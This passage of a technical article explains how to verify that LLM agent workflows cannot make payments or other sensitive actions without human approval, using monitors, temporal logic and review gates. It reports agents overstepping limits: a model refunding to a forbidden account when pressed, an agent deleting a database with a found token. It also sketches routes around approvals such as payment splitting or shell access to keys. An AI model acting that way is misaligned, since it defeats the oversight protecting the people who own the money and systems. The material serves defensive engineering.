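If several rules apply to one transition, the monitor applies them in this order. For example, the approve transition also enters Execute, so the monitor moves to approved before it checks the entry. A transition from Execute back to itself would return the monitor to unapproved and then move it to violated.

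The checker now searches pairs of control state and monitor state, much as it searched pairs of controllers for the deadlock over locks. It starts from the pair (Intake, unapproved), and each transition updates both parts. Eight control states and three monitor states give at most 24 pairs, but the original refund controller can reach only eight. The monitor state is approved at Execute and unapproved at the other seven control states. No reachable pair includes violated, so no path leads to a payment without a fresh approval.

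After the transition from Retry to Execute is added, the search reaches a ninth pair, (Execute, violated). The witness path is Intake, Plan, AwaitConfirm, Execute, Verify, Retry, Execute. A search of control states alone would have skipped the second visit to Execute because it had already visited that state.

Agentproof also searches pairs of this kind. There are at most as many pairs as control states times monitor states, so this three-state monitor makes the search at most three times as large. If a workflow has several sensitive actions, a checker can run a separate search for each one, which avoids multiplying the monitors' state counts together.

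A team might decide that one approval should cover up to three payment attempts. It can add a counter to the monitor that each approval sets to three and each attempt reduces by one. The search then reports only a fourth attempt on the same approval.

The same monitor can also block payments during live runs, but its last rule then needs to change. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes an attempted action from a completed one. If the monitor stays in the violated state after the controller has blocked an unapproved attempt, a policy of blocking on every violation will also block later valid requests. A live monitor should block the attempt and stay in the unapproved state, so that the agent can still ask for approval and continue.

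### Approval before the action or after it

Many tools let developers write ordering rules as formulas, which are easy to get backwards. One of Agentproof's example policies, meant to require approval for software releases, is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. The F stands for "eventually", so the formula requires approval after each deployment, instead of before it.

Agentproof's policy needs to require approval before deployment. *Precedence Property Pattern* describes this kind of rule, in which one event is a necessary precondition for another. The current policy is a response rule, which requires one event to follow another. Swapping its two events would require every approval to lead to a deployment but would still allow deployments without approval, because a response rule allows effects to occur without causes, as *Response Property Pattern* notes.

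Linear temporal logic is a standard language for such rules. A formula is true or false at each step of a run, and the run satisfies the formula if it is true at the first step.

| Formula | What it means at a given step |
|---|---|
| ¬*p* | *p* is false at this step |
| *p* ∧ *q* | *p* and *q* are both true |
| *p* → *q* | If *p* is true, so is *q* |
| X *p* | *p* is true at the next step |
| F *p* | *p* is true now or at some later step |
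| G *p* | *p* is true now and at every later step |
| *p* U *q* | *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true at every step until then |
| *p* W *q* | Either *p* U *q* is true, or *p* is true now and at every later step |

For the refund controller, let *pay* be true at each step that enters Execute, and *approve* at each step that takes the approve transition. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of formulas for common requirements, gives the form for precedence, which here becomes:

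¬*pay* W *approve*

The formula means that a run makes no payment before an approval, and none at all if there is never an approval. It uses W (weak until) because U (until) would require every run to contain an approval, so a run that ended in Cancelled after a rejection would break the rule. In the refund controller, *approve* and *pay* become true at the same step. The formula allows this because it forbids payment only at earlier steps.

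This is the policy that the search without approve transitions checks. The stricter policy, with a fresh approval for each payment, is:

(¬*pay* W *approve*) ∧ G(*pay* → X(¬*pay* W *approve*))

The part after ∧ requires that, from the step after any payment, there is no further payment until a new approval. If a finite run ends with a payment, it has no next step, so X has to count as true there or the formula would reject a correct run.

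After a deployment, Agentproof's monitor waits for an approval and reports a violation only if another deployment comes first. It therefore does not apply the F in the deployment policy literally. The table compares this monitor with three possible rules on five short runs.

| Run | Approval before the first deployment | Fresh approval before every deployment | Approval after every deployment | Agentproof's monitor |
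|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve, deploy | satisfied | satisfied | broken | no violation |
| deploy, approve | broken | broken | satisfied | no violation |
| deploy | broken | broken | broken | no violation |
| approve, deploy, deploy | satisfied | broken | broken | violation |
| approve, deploy, approve, deploy | satisfied | satisfied | broken | no violation |

A workflow that deploys once without approval would therefore pass. The monitor catches a reused approval, and combining it with a rule that requires approval before the first deployment would enforce exactly the stricter policy. But that rule is awkward to write in Agentproof's language, whose until rules have no "not". A developer could tag every step that isn't a deployment and require that tag until the approval. This would work only on live or recorded runs, because in the search done before the workflow itself is deployed, steps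 carry only their kind and the names of their tools.

Response rules suit other requirements. The rule language in *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), for example, can require every search to lead eventually to a citation. But such a rule can't stop an action in time. Elkoussy and Perez check each proposed tool call against the steps so far and block calls that definitely break a rule, but they leave liveness rules like this one until the run is over. A controller can enforce "approval before payment" when the agent tries to pay, but it would discover a breach of "approval after payment" only after the money had gone.

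### Approving one payment and making another

The monitor treats all approvals alike because a control state doesn't include the amount or account number. Suppose a developer adds a state called FillForm between AwaitConfirm and Execute, where the model copies the approved refund into the bank's payment form. Every payment still follows a fresh approval, but the model enters the amount and account number after the person has approved them, and could enter different ones.

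A graph search can't determine whether the amounts differ, but it can find paths where they could change after confirmation. The developer marks every state that can alter the payment details, and the monitor returns to unapproved whenever the run enters one. The search then reports the path Intake→Plan→AwaitConfirm→FillForm→Execute. Moving FillForm ahead of AwaitConfirm removes the fault and lets the staff member see the completed payment details before confirming.

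The running controller has to compare the actual values. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, call this requirement effect binding, meaning that an approval covers one exact action and the system carries out only that action. European rules for online payments already work this way. The code a payer enters is valid only for the amount and payee shown. In the system Kodathala and colleagues built, a gateway outside the agent's control stores the proposed call, shows it to the user and then runs the stored version. If the agent resubmits the call with different details, the gateway refuses it.

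Many agent frameworks do not bind an approval to the exact action by default. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight approval mechanisms for this binding. Three passed, one passed partly and four failed. LangGraph's failed because it runs whatever arguments the saved state contains when the run resumes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also lists LangGraph's interrupt function among the mechanisms that tie an approval to a tool and not to the literal command.

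Kodathala and colleagues also found that five mechanisms would repeat an approved action if the software restored an earlier saved state and resumed from it. A search of the control graph with the three-state monitor would miss this, because the graph has no transition for restoring a saved state. Their remedy is to give each approval a unique number and an expiry time, and to record its use outside the run.

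Rules about values can also link an approval to an action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language in which a developer can require an agent to open a file before reading that same file. A similar rule could require every refund to follow an approval for the same order, amount and account. Since the rule requires only one matching earlier call, a single approval could cover any number of identical refunds, so the rule would also need to limit reuse.

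Some payment details don't need a person's judgement. In a retail test by Kamath and colleagues, the policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt, but still tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account when the customer insisted. When software enforced the rule, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

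*MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that separates rules about the order of calls from limits on their arguments. It expresses the ordering rules in temporal logic and the argument limits as formulas for a constraint solver. Unlike a graph that lists each state individually, the solver can handle values with no fixed upper limit.

### The wrong task, the wrong person and old approvals

An agent can also act on an approval meant for a different task. Ferrando tested this with an agent that needed approval to send an incident report. Of eight requests to send a report, six lacked the right approval or broke a rule about the report's destination or content. With a separate approval record for each incident, the monitors blocked all six and allowed the two valid requests. When Ferrando removed the information about which incident each event belonged to, one report went out on another incident's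 approval. The same could happen with refunds if one controller handled several requests but stored a single "approved" value.

The label "approve" doesn't show who gave the approval either. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case in which an agent twice asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both times the confirmation came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner. A developer can split the approve transition in two, one for people with authority over the refund and one for everyone else, and let only the first move the monitor to its approved state. A search can then confirm that the second never leads to Execute.

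The running controller still has to identify the person reliably, for example through a staff login. It can't rely on the model's output for this. In Ferrando's tests, a statement in the report request that someone had approved it did not count as approval.

If both the finance and fraud teams must approve, the monitor needs five states: no approval, finance only, fraud only, both, and violated. Combining these with the refund controller's eight control states gives at most 40 pairs.

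In the original refund controller, an approval can't become outdated because it leads directly to Execute. An approval could expire if approved refunds waited overnight in a state called Queue. The developer can model this by letting the monitor move from approved to unapproved at any time during the wait. The search will then report the transition from Queue to Execute as a shortcut, unless the controller checks the approval's age when a refund leaves Queue and sends refunds with expired approvals back to AwaitConfirm.

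Ferrando shows a different way to limit an approval's age, by counting steps. In one example, an agent may repair a system only if there was an approval within the last six steps and a backup checkpoint within the last three. The monitor counts only the steps it receives, so if a developer filters out diagnostic events to reduce the load, the agent may act on the same approval for longer. Limiting an approval's age to a fixed time, such as one hour, requires timestamps.

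### Exemptions for small amounts

A company may decide that refunds of up to $20 don't need approval. The controller then has a transition from Plan to Execute with a guard on the amount, and the removal test reports Intake→Plan→Execute. This path does skip confirmation, but the policy allows it. It is better to label the transition "exempt" and have the monitor treat it as an approval for one payment than to switch off the test, which would hide any other shortcuts. The search will still report a second payment made through Retry→Execute, even for a small refund.

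The exemption is only as reliable as its guard. AWS advises against relying on a language model to classify a request's risk if the model reads the same untrusted content as the request, because that content could lead it to give a lower rating. Ordinary code should make the decision, and it should check the same amount that Execute pays.

An agent can also get around a limit on each payment by splitting a large payment into smaller ones, since ten refunds of $20 add up to $200. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that an action can be acceptable on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden. It proposes showing the reviewer the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier ones.

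For refunds, the workflow could add a running total to the full state and require approval once the total passes a limit. If each refund is a separate run, the workflow has to store each customer's total outside the controller and carry it from one run to the next. A search that starts every run with the total at zero would miss the problem.

Standing approvals raise similar problems because a person approves a type of operation once, and the agent then carries out later operations of that type without asking. AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, resource or parameter pattern, and advises against approving all future operations of a given type.

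## Finding new shortcuts when a workflow is revised

Developers often revise workflows, and any revision can open a shortcut in a controller that passed every earlier check. A reviewer usually sees only the added and removed lines. These might show a new transition from Plan to Execute, but not whether a run can reach Plan without approval or whether Execute pays out money, because those facts depend on unchanged parts of the graph.

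### Testing one new transition

A checker can get both answers from the old version by deleting the approve transitions, as in the test for existing shortcuts, and running two searches. A forward search from the start finds *A*, the states a run can reach without approval. A backward search from the sensitive states finds *B*, the states from which a run can reach a sensitive action without approval, including the sensitive states themselves.

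If the old version has no shortcuts, adding a transition from *u* to *v* that isn't itself an approval creates one exactly when *u* is in *A* and *v* is in *B*. When both are true, a run can reach *u*, take the new transition and continue from *v* to the sensitive action, all without approval. Conversely, any shortcut in the new version must use the new transition, because the old version had none. The part of the shortcut before the first use of that transition shows that *u* is in *A*, and the part after the last use shows that *v* is in *B*.

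In the refund controller, *A* contains Intake, Plan, AwaitConfirm and Cancelled, and *B* contains only Execute. Verify and Retry are not in *B* because a run in either state needs an approval before it can pay again.

| New transition | Starts in *A* | Ends in *B* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan→Execute | yes | yes | shortcut |
| Cancelled→Execute | yes | yes | shortcut, which pays refunds that staff rejected |
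| Plan→Cancelled | yes | no | no shortcut |
| Retry→Plan | no | no | no shortcut |
| Retry→Execute | no | yes | no shortcut, but one approval can now cover two payments |

Of the 64 possible transitions between the eight states, only the four from a state in *A* to Execute would create a shortcut. One of these four is a second transition from AwaitConfirm to Execute, such as one triggered by a timeout, in addition to the approved one.

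Deleting a transition can't create a shortcut, because it only removes paths. It can create a dead end or a trap, so the checks for those still have to run on every revision.

### Edits that are harmless on their own

Suppose a developer adds a state called AutoPolicy, in which a program applies the company's refund rules, and the transitions Plan→AutoPolicy and AutoPolicy→Execute. AutoPolicy has no connections in the old graph, so it is in neither *A* nor *B*, and the test accepts each transition when checking it separately. Together, the two transitions form the shortcut Intake→Plan→AutoPolicy→Execute.

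Two developers could also add one transition each in separate changes. Each change would pass when checked against the current version, but the shortcut would appear once both were merged. The checker therefore has to search the whole graph as it will be after merging.

This takes little time at the size of most agent workflows. Xavier and colleagues used workflows of 5 to 12 nodes in their benchmark, and their structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds on a 50-node graph.

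*A* and *B* are still useful for preventing mistakes, because a workflow editor could compute them once and warn a developer who draws a transition from a state in *A* to a state in *B*. Every new shortcut contains at least one new transition, so the checker can mark the new transitions on the witness path.

### Repeating the test with the approval monitor

To catch a reused approval, as with Retry→Execute, the checker repeats the test on pairs of one control state and one monitor state. It keeps the approve transitions this time, because the monitor records them. *A* is now the set of pairs that a run can reach, and *B* is the set of pairs from which the monitor can reach its violated state.

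In the old refund controller, *A* contains eight pairs, including (Retry, unapproved). *B* contains only pairs in which the monitor is already in the violated state, because the controller can enter Execute only through an approval. The new transition goes from (Retry, unapproved) to (Execute, violated), so the test flags it.

Testing a single transition can also miss a violation here, because one new transition between control states can become several transitions between pairs. Suppose the monitor has the counter that lets one approval cover three payment attempts. In the old controller, a run always reaches Retry after one approved attempt, with two left. Taking the new transition, Retry→Execute, uses one of those two and breaks no rule. But a run can take this transition three times, and the third time it makes a fourth attempt on the same approval. Only a search of all the pairs in the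 new version will find this violation.

### Changes that add no visible transition

Some revisions open a shortcut without changing the drawn graph, so comparing drawings of the old and new versions is not enough. Chen and colleagues collected 783 workflow bugs from the issue trackers of 13 agent frameworks and estimate that roughly three quarters were invisible in the graph's layout. Many of these bugs were unrelated to approval, such as two steps overwriting each other's data, so the figure doesn't measure how common hidden shortcuts are.

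One such change is a looser guard. Suppose a revision raises the limit for refunds without approval from $20 to $2,000. The exempt transition from Plan to Execute already existed, so the checker has to compare the old and new guards and look for a value that only the new one allows. A solver can do this for simple numerical conditions. For other guards, the checker can flag any change in the text for review.

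In LangChain's middleware for human approval, a guard of this kind is an optional function that checks a tool call's arguments and returns false if the call can run without a pause. According to LangChain, the function runs again when the agent resumes, and if it returns false then, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. If a team loosens the guard while a call is waiting for review, the call could therefore run despite being rejected.

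A new tool can make an existing step sensitive. If a developer lets the model issue store credit inside Plan, the state keeps its name and transitions, but the model can now give money away there. LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the reference page for the same middleware, says that a tool with no entry in the approval settings is approved automatically. Renaming a tool could therefore remove its protection if the entry keeps the old name. The checker has to compare the tools each state can call before and after the revision, and treat an unfamiliar tool as sensitive until someone classifies it.

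Renaming a confirmation state can also mislead a checker. Agentproof treats a LangGraph node as a human step if its name contains "human". If a developer renames human_review to sign_off, the removal test no longer deletes it and may report a shortcut that doesn't exist. It is worse to miss a real shortcut, which could happen with a node called humanize_reply, in which a model makes an email sound friendlier. The node would count as a human step and hide any shortcut that runs through it. Xavier and colleagues plan to look for LangGraph's interrupt markers instead. The checker should compare the approve transitions using a stored list, not infer them from names.

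Developers often declare error handling separately from ordinary transitions. In Common Agent Runtime's *car-workflow*, a Rust library for multi-stage agent workflows, a stage can name another stage to run as compensation, which usually means undoing work after a failure. The library's checker confirms that the named stage exists, but its breadth-first search follows only ordinary transitions. The checker would therefore miss a compensation route that leads to a payment, and would report a stage used only for compensation as unreachable. A checker should add a transition for every error handler and timeout before it compares the two versions of the workflow.

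Revisions can also add new ways to start a run. For example, a nightly job might pick up refunds that failed for technical reasons and start each one at Execute. A search from Intake would miss this new path. The checker has to compare the lists of entry points, including scheduled jobs and administrators' commands, and search from all of them with the monitor starting in the unapproved state.

### Saved runs under a new graph

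A run waiting for a person may stay in storage for days, and the workflow can change in the meantime. LangChain's *Backward compatibility* explains that LangGraph immediately applies the latest graph to every saved run. The saved copies, called checkpoints, don't include the transitions. LangChain describes adding or rerouting transitions between existing nodes as safe for these runs, meaning that they will still load and continue, but such a change can make them skip an approval step.

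Suppose the old version checks for fraud before asking for approval, and the new version checks afterwards.

- Old version: Plan→FraudCheck→AwaitConfirm→Execute
- New version: Plan→AwaitConfirm→FraudCheck→Execute

Neither version has a shortcut on its own, but a run saved in FraudCheck under the old version has no approval yet, and when it resumes under the new version it goes straight to Execute. To find this fault, the checker searches the new graph from its entry points and from every pair that was reachable in the old version. One of these pairs is (FraudCheck, unapproved), which leads to (Execute, violated).

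This search can raise a false alarm, because there may be no saved run in FraudCheck when the new version goes live. The team can check for one, or let old runs finish before deploying. LangGraph has no searchable index of saved runs, but LangChain's deployment platform can list those that are interrupted or busy. Removing or renaming a node has a more obvious effect. A run paused there fails when it resumes, because LangGraph can't find the node.

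Sometimes a team wants runs that have already started to keep following the old rules. For this, LangChain recommends storing a version number at the start of each run and branching on it later. In its example, new runs go through an added policy_check step, while old runs skip it. This is reasonable for many changes, but not if the new step is an approval added after an unsafe payment, since every old run could repeat the mistake. A graph search would report the branch for old runs as a shortcut, and the team would have to decide whether to allow it until those runs finish.

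Microsoft's Agent Framework also lets developers load a checkpoint into a newly built workflow. According to the blog post *Visualizing and checkpointing workflows in Microsoft Agent Framework*, each checkpoint contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the graph, so the framework can detect changes. The hash can identify the saved runs that need the extra search, but it can't show whether a change is dangerous. Microsoft warns developers never to load checkpoints from untrusted sources. Someone who could edit a checkpoint might, for example, mark a run as approved.

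Frameworks also differ on what happens to work done before a pause. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which tests how agent frameworks save and resume runs, points out that CrewAI promises not to repeat completed work, while LlamaIndex tells developers to make earlier work safe to repeat. None of the frameworks it evaluated provides a contract for resuming that a program could check. A checker therefore has to account for where each framework restarts a run and include a transition back to any step the framework may repeat.

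### Versions that add no new behaviour

A stricter test requires the new version to do nothing that the old one couldn't. Formally, every path from the start of the new version must also be a path from the start of the old one:

*paths*(new) ⊆ *paths*(old)

In this comparison, a path is a sequence of actions and answers, so rearranging the states doesn't count as a change if the sequences stay the same.

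If the old version is safe and the new one passes this test, the new one is safe too, because any shortcut in it would also be a path in the old version. This assumes that the paths record approvals and sensitive actions, and that the policy hasn't changed. But a new version can fail the test without having a shortcut. Adding a second approval between AwaitConfirm and Execute makes the controller safer, but it creates paths that the old version didn't have. Sending the customer an email after the payment also creates new paths.

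The test suits revisions meant only to tidy up a workflow or remove something from it. It doesn't detect lost behaviour. Deleting Retry→AwaitConfirm adds no paths, so the new version passes even though Retry is now a dead end.

Semantic differencing compares what two versions can do rather than how they are drawn. *ADDiff* (Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe, 2014) presents a tool that does this for activity diagrams, which are flowcharts that can include variables and parallel branches. The tool looks for a diff trace, a run of one diagram in which the other can match every step except the last. Two steps match if they have the same action and the same values for any inputs the diagrams share. The tool searches breadth-first through pairs of matching states, one from each diagram. This resembles the search with the approval monitor, with the old version in place of the monitor.

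If there are no diff traces, every run of the first diagram is also possible in the second. Comparing the diagrams in both directions shows whether a revision adds behaviour, removes it, does both or does neither.

One example from Maoz and colleagues is a company's procedure for new employees. In the second version, an employee could be assigned to a project before receiving a key card, and so be unable to enter the building. Their tool shows that the third version removes some behaviour, including the run with this fault, and adds none. When they compared the second version with the fourth, an ordinary comparison tool listed 23 additions and removals. Their tool produced three diff traces, two for runs that were no longer possible and one for a new run.

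In another example, a designer replaced a repeated sequence of four steps with a loop and a counter. The diagrams look quite different, but the tool found no diff traces in either direction, so the designer could adopt the new version without changing how the company worked.

The tool treats a renamed action as a new one, and Maoz and colleagues had to correct such cases by hand. It can also produce too many traces to read: it found 128 for one pair of business process models, even though it reports only one shortest trace for each combination of input values. *Summarizing Semantic Model Differences* (2014) describes how to group traces that contain the same actions and differ only in their variable values.

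The method also assumes that the current state and the next action determine the next state. Otherwise, a checker has to track the set of states in the old workflow that could match the run so far, and the number of such sets can grow exponentially.

Semantic differencing can reveal mistakes even when nobody has written down a rule. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) compared versions of a university's rules about grades. A careless revision gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. The comparison listed eight kinds of request that the new policy allowed and the old one didn't. A person still had to notice that four of them were wrong because they involved final grades, which the revision shouldn't have affected. After a correction, the list contained only teaching assistants' access to internal grades.

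The tool can also check a rule about the change itself, for example that it doesn't affect access to final grades. This works even if the overall policy doesn't satisfy any rule. If a developer says a revision of the refund controller affects only customer emails, a checker could ignore the email steps and require all paths to Execute to stay the same.

Fisler and colleagues took two milliseconds to compare two versions of a real access policy with 50 variables. Comparing workflows, however, requires a search, because a workflow's behaviour depends on the order of its steps, whereas an access policy applies to each request separately.

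### A gate in code review

These checks give the most protection when they run automatically on every proposed change and block any change that fails. Xavier and colleagues propose making Agentproof a mandatory step that works this way, with contributors able to edit the workflow but not the checker, the graph extractor or the pipeline that runs them. This could also stop a malicious contributor from adding a route around an approval. Xavier and colleagues know of no such attack on agent workflows so far, and they haven't tested whether an attacker could design a graph that passes all their checks. They advise rechecking a workflow that can change its own graph during a run after each such change.

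The gate needs a policy file that lists the harmless tools, the required approvals and any exemptions. It treats every other tool as sensitive. The main check can be written in about fifteen lines:

```
check(old, new, policy):
    fresh = all (s, unapproved) where s is an entry point of new
    saved = all (s, m) in reachable(old, policy) where s is still in new
    parent = {}
    for starts in [fresh, saved]:
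        queue = []
        for (s, m) in starts:
            add(queue, parent, (s, enter(m, s)), none)
        while queue is not empty:
            (s, m) = remove the first pair from queue
            if m is violated:
                return FAIL, path(parent, (s, m))
            for t in transitions of new out of s:
                m2 = enter(after(m, t), t.target)
                add(queue, parent, (t.target, m2), (s, m))
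    return PASS
```

The function `add` puts a pair in the queue and stores its parent, unless the search has already found that pair. The other two functions apply the monitor's rules. `after` handles leaving a state and receiving an approval or a valid exemption, and `enter` handles entering a state. The search covers new runs before saved ones, so the witness path for an ordinary shortcut starts at an entry point.

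This design fails safely after several of the hidden changes. A new or renamed tool counts as sensitive because it isn't on the list of harmless ones. An exemption includes the text of its guard, so it stops being valid if someone changes the guard. If a developer renames AwaitConfirm, the approval in the policy file no longer matches, and the gate reports the normal route to payment as a shortcut. In each case the team has to update the policy before the change can go through.

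The failure message should include the witness path and mark what is new. For the revision with AutoPolicy, it could read:

```
Execute can pay a refund without approval:
Intake → Plan → AutoPolicy → Execute
New transitions: Plan → AutoPolicy, AutoPolicy → Execute
```

The gate should also list states that were reachable in the old version but not in the new one. The checker in Common Agent Runtime only warns about an unreachable stage and still treats the workflow as valid. That is reasonable for a stage that has been unused for months, but a revision that makes AwaitConfirm unreachable should fail the check.

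Each exemption should include an owner and a reason, so that later reviewers know whom to ask and can tell when the exemption is out of date. For example, an exemption for old runs that skip a new approval can be removed once those runs have all finished. A team that adds the gate to an existing workflow can fix any shortcuts it finds or record them as exemptions, and the gate will then report only new ones.

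A developer could get any shortcut past the gate by listing the payment tool as harmless in the policy file. The gate should therefore use the policy file from the current version, not the one in the proposed change. Someone responsible for the payments needs to review changes to the policy file separately, before any workflow relies on a new exemption.

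## Whether the checked graph matches the running controller

Every check so far searches a graph, but it is a program that pays the refunds. If the program can do something the graph leaves out, the agent can skip confirmation even though the graph has no shortcut. Getting from "the graph has no shortcut" to "the agent cannot pay without approval" takes four premises:

- The graph contains every transition the program can make.
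- The labels are correct. A transition marked "approve" happens only when a person approves, and every tool that can pay out money is marked as sensitive.
- The agent can use a sensitive tool only in the states that the graph lists for it.
- The running program follows the graph that the checker searched.

Suppose all four premises hold and a run still pays without approval. The payment used a sensitive tool, so the run was in a state in *E*. It reached that state through transitions in the graph, none of which was an approve transition, because nobody approved. Those transitions form a shortcut, which the search would have found. So if a run pays without approval, at least one premise is false.

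### Steps that choose their successor at run time

Xavier and colleagues call an extracted graph correct if it has the same steps as the workflow and exactly the transitions the workflow permits. The shortcut check only requires that the graph include every permitted transition, because a missing transition can hide a shortcut, while an extra one can only raise a false alarm.

How hard it is to find every transition depends on the framework. A normal LangGraph edge specifies its source and target nodes, so an extractor can copy it. For a conditional edge, the developer can add a dictionary that maps each output of the routing function to a node, and the extractor can read the possible targets from it. Without a dictionary, the extractor has to work out the possible targets from the function's code.

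A LangGraph node can choose its successor by returning a Command object. LangChain says developers should annotate such a node with its permitted destinations, which LangGraph uses to draw the graph's edges. But Python doesn't enforce annotations when a program runs, so a node annotated with only AwaitConfirm could still go to Execute, and the drawn graph wouldn't show the skipped confirmation.

In LangGraph, a Command adds to a node's declared edges rather than replacing them. Suppose a developer makes Plan return a Command that leads to AwaitConfirm, but forgets to delete an old edge from Plan to Execute. LangGraph follows both, so the workflow pays the refund while it waits for someone to approve the payment. LangChain warns against mixing Commands and declared edges for this reason.

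If a checker can't tell where a step leads, it can assume that the step could lead to any step, which is called over-approximation. This can't miss a shortcut that starts with an unknown transition, but it can raise many false alarms. In the refund controller, one unknown transition is enough to cause a false alarm. If Verify might lead anywhere, it might lead to Execute, and the approval monitor will report a second payment on a used approval. Xavier and colleagues also treat every conditional edge as possible, and have not measured how many false alarms this causes. A developer can avoid these alarms by wrapping the routing function in code that stops the run if the function returns a name outside a fixed list.

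Extra transitions can also hide other faults. If the checker assumes that Poll might lead anywhere, it finds a path from Poll to Done and misses the trap between Pending and Poll. The backward search should therefore use only transitions the program is known to have, while the forward search should use all possible ones.

### Recovering the graph from source code

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds a graph from an agent's source code. The program recognises 143 constructs from five frameworks, such as the calls that create an agent, register a tool or hand a task to another agent. It then traces each name back to its definition.

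In one example, a research agent can hand over to an operations agent that has a tool for sending email. The tool's definition requires approval for every call. AgentFlow finds this setting and places the approval between the operations agent and the tool in its graph. A checker could run the removal test on this graph without guessing from a step's name whether a person is involved.

AgentFlow over-approximates too. Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 open-source projects to find places where text in a prompt could influence a call to a sensitive tool, and it flagged 238 projects. Two of the researchers checked 100 individual reports and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real but AgentFlow had overestimated how dangerous the tool was, for example when the tool only read files. So over-approximating the paths caused at most two of the 27 false alarms.

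They also checked 100 agents that had sensitive tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found nine missed risks. The causes included tools attached at run time and developers' own orchestration code. These misses are more worrying than the false alarms, because a search can't find a shortcut through a transition that the extractor missed. The check covered prompts that could reach tools, not missing approvals, so it gives only a rough idea of how many shortcuts a search would miss.

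### Steps and tools with the wrong label

Agentproof recognises LangGraph's human steps by name, so it can mislabel them. Xavier and colleagues suggest looking for the markers that make LangGraph pause before or after a node, and also searching the node's code for calls that wait for input. The markers alone are not enough, because LangGraph's interrupt function pauses a run from inside a node. The most reliable method is for developers to label human steps explicitly, but they have to remember to do so.

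A workflow can pause for confirmation and still mishandle the person's answer. Suppose the approval page returns the text "yes" or "no", and the node tests it with `if answer:`. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so "no" leads to Execute and a rejected refund gets paid. The graph has separate approve and reject transitions, so searching it won't reveal the mistake, but a short test that sends each possible answer and checks the next state will.

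Tools can also have the wrong label. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that the protocol's tool labels are minimal and optional, and that its guidance is to treat tools as untrusted. They propose compulsory labels for what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A company can probably rely on such labels for its own tools, but would need trusted vendors or certification for anyone else's.

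Doshi and colleagues note that people who get too many confirmation requests stop paying attention to them. If every tool were marked as sensitive, the approvals would soon mean little.

### Another way to the payment tool

An agent can bypass a confirmation state if a free-form step has the same credential as the guarded step. LangGraph nodes are ordinary functions that can run any code. Suppose every step can read the key to the payment service, and the model can run shell commands in the Plan state. The model can then read the key and send a payment request itself, and the controller will record only that the run is in Plan. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in much the same way, using a token it found in an unrelated file.

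A checker can account for this if it records what each step can access. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) reduces an agent's whole transcript to a short list of true-or-false facts, one of which is whether the agent "holds write capability". For the refund controller, a checker could record which states can access the payment key and add a transition from each of them to Execute. The search would then print Intake→Plan→Execute.

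AgentFlow lists the tools each agent can call, but it doesn't analyse what happens inside a tool, so it wouldn't show that a shell command can read the key. It is safer to keep the key where the agent can't read it, in a separate payment service that accepts requests only from Execute. Doshi and colleagues argue more generally that a component independent of the agent should intercept every tool call.

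### One table for the checker and the controller

The graph and the program can't drift apart if both come from the same table. The developer writes the transitions once, the checker searches them, and the controller looks them up at run time:

```
TABLE = {
    ("Intake", "read"): "Plan",
    ("Plan", "drafted"): "AwaitConfirm",
    ("AwaitConfirm", "approve"): "Execute",
    ("AwaitConfirm", "revise"): "Plan",
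    ("AwaitConfirm", "reject"): "Cancelled",
    ("Execute", "sent"): "Verify",
    ("Verify", "paid"): "Done",
    ("Verify", "failed"): "Retry",
    ("Retry", "ready"): "AwaitConfirm",
}

def move(run, event):
    if (run.state, event) not in TABLE:
        raise MoveRefused(run.state, event)
    run.state = TABLE[run.state, event]
    save(run)
```

A step reports what happened but doesn't choose the next state. If the model writes "approve" during Plan, the controller rejects it because the table has no entry for "approve" in that state. The three events at AwaitConfirm must come from the staff login page, not the model, and only the controller may change `run.state`. If the controller is in a different programming language, a developer can generate its code from the table, but the guarantee then also depends on the generator.

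*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method when a language model writes a new plan for each task. Each plan is a graph whose transitions have guards and call tools. Before the agent calls any tool, the program verifier Dafny checks that the plan follows the company's rules and can't get stuck. To show that it can't get stuck, Dafny must prove that at least one guard is true in every state, for all values the variables can have there. This would catch the refund controller's deadlock at Verify, where neither guard is true after the fourth failed payment. The plan normally only guides the agent, while a monitor blocks calls that break the rules. A strict mode for high-stakes workflows permits only the transitions in the plan.

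Saved runs can still break the match, because a run that began under one version of the table may resume under another. The search from saved states covers changes to the table, but a change inside a step can also break the match. When a paused LangGraph node restarts, it reuses the results it has already stored. LangChain warns that changing the order of the pauses in a node can match these results to the wrong pauses. For example, a node might ask a staff member whether the account number is correct and then whether to pay. If a new version swaps the two questions while a run is waiting for the second answer, the stored "yes" about the account number could count as approval of the payment. To prevent this, the controller can store a version number with each run and refuse to resume it under code that nobody has checked for runs from that version.

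### Enforcing the order of tool calls

An agent that chooses its own steps has no transition table, but software can still check the order of its tool calls. Agent-C, a system built by Kamath and colleagues, records every call in a run. When the model proposes another call, Agent-C combines the record, the proposed call and the rules into a logical formula. A solver determines whether the run could still be completed within the rules. If it couldn't, Agent-C blocks the call.

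One rule requires the agent to identify a customer by email before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. The record of calls may not show who owns the order, so the tool's developer supplies a function that looks up the owner in the database.

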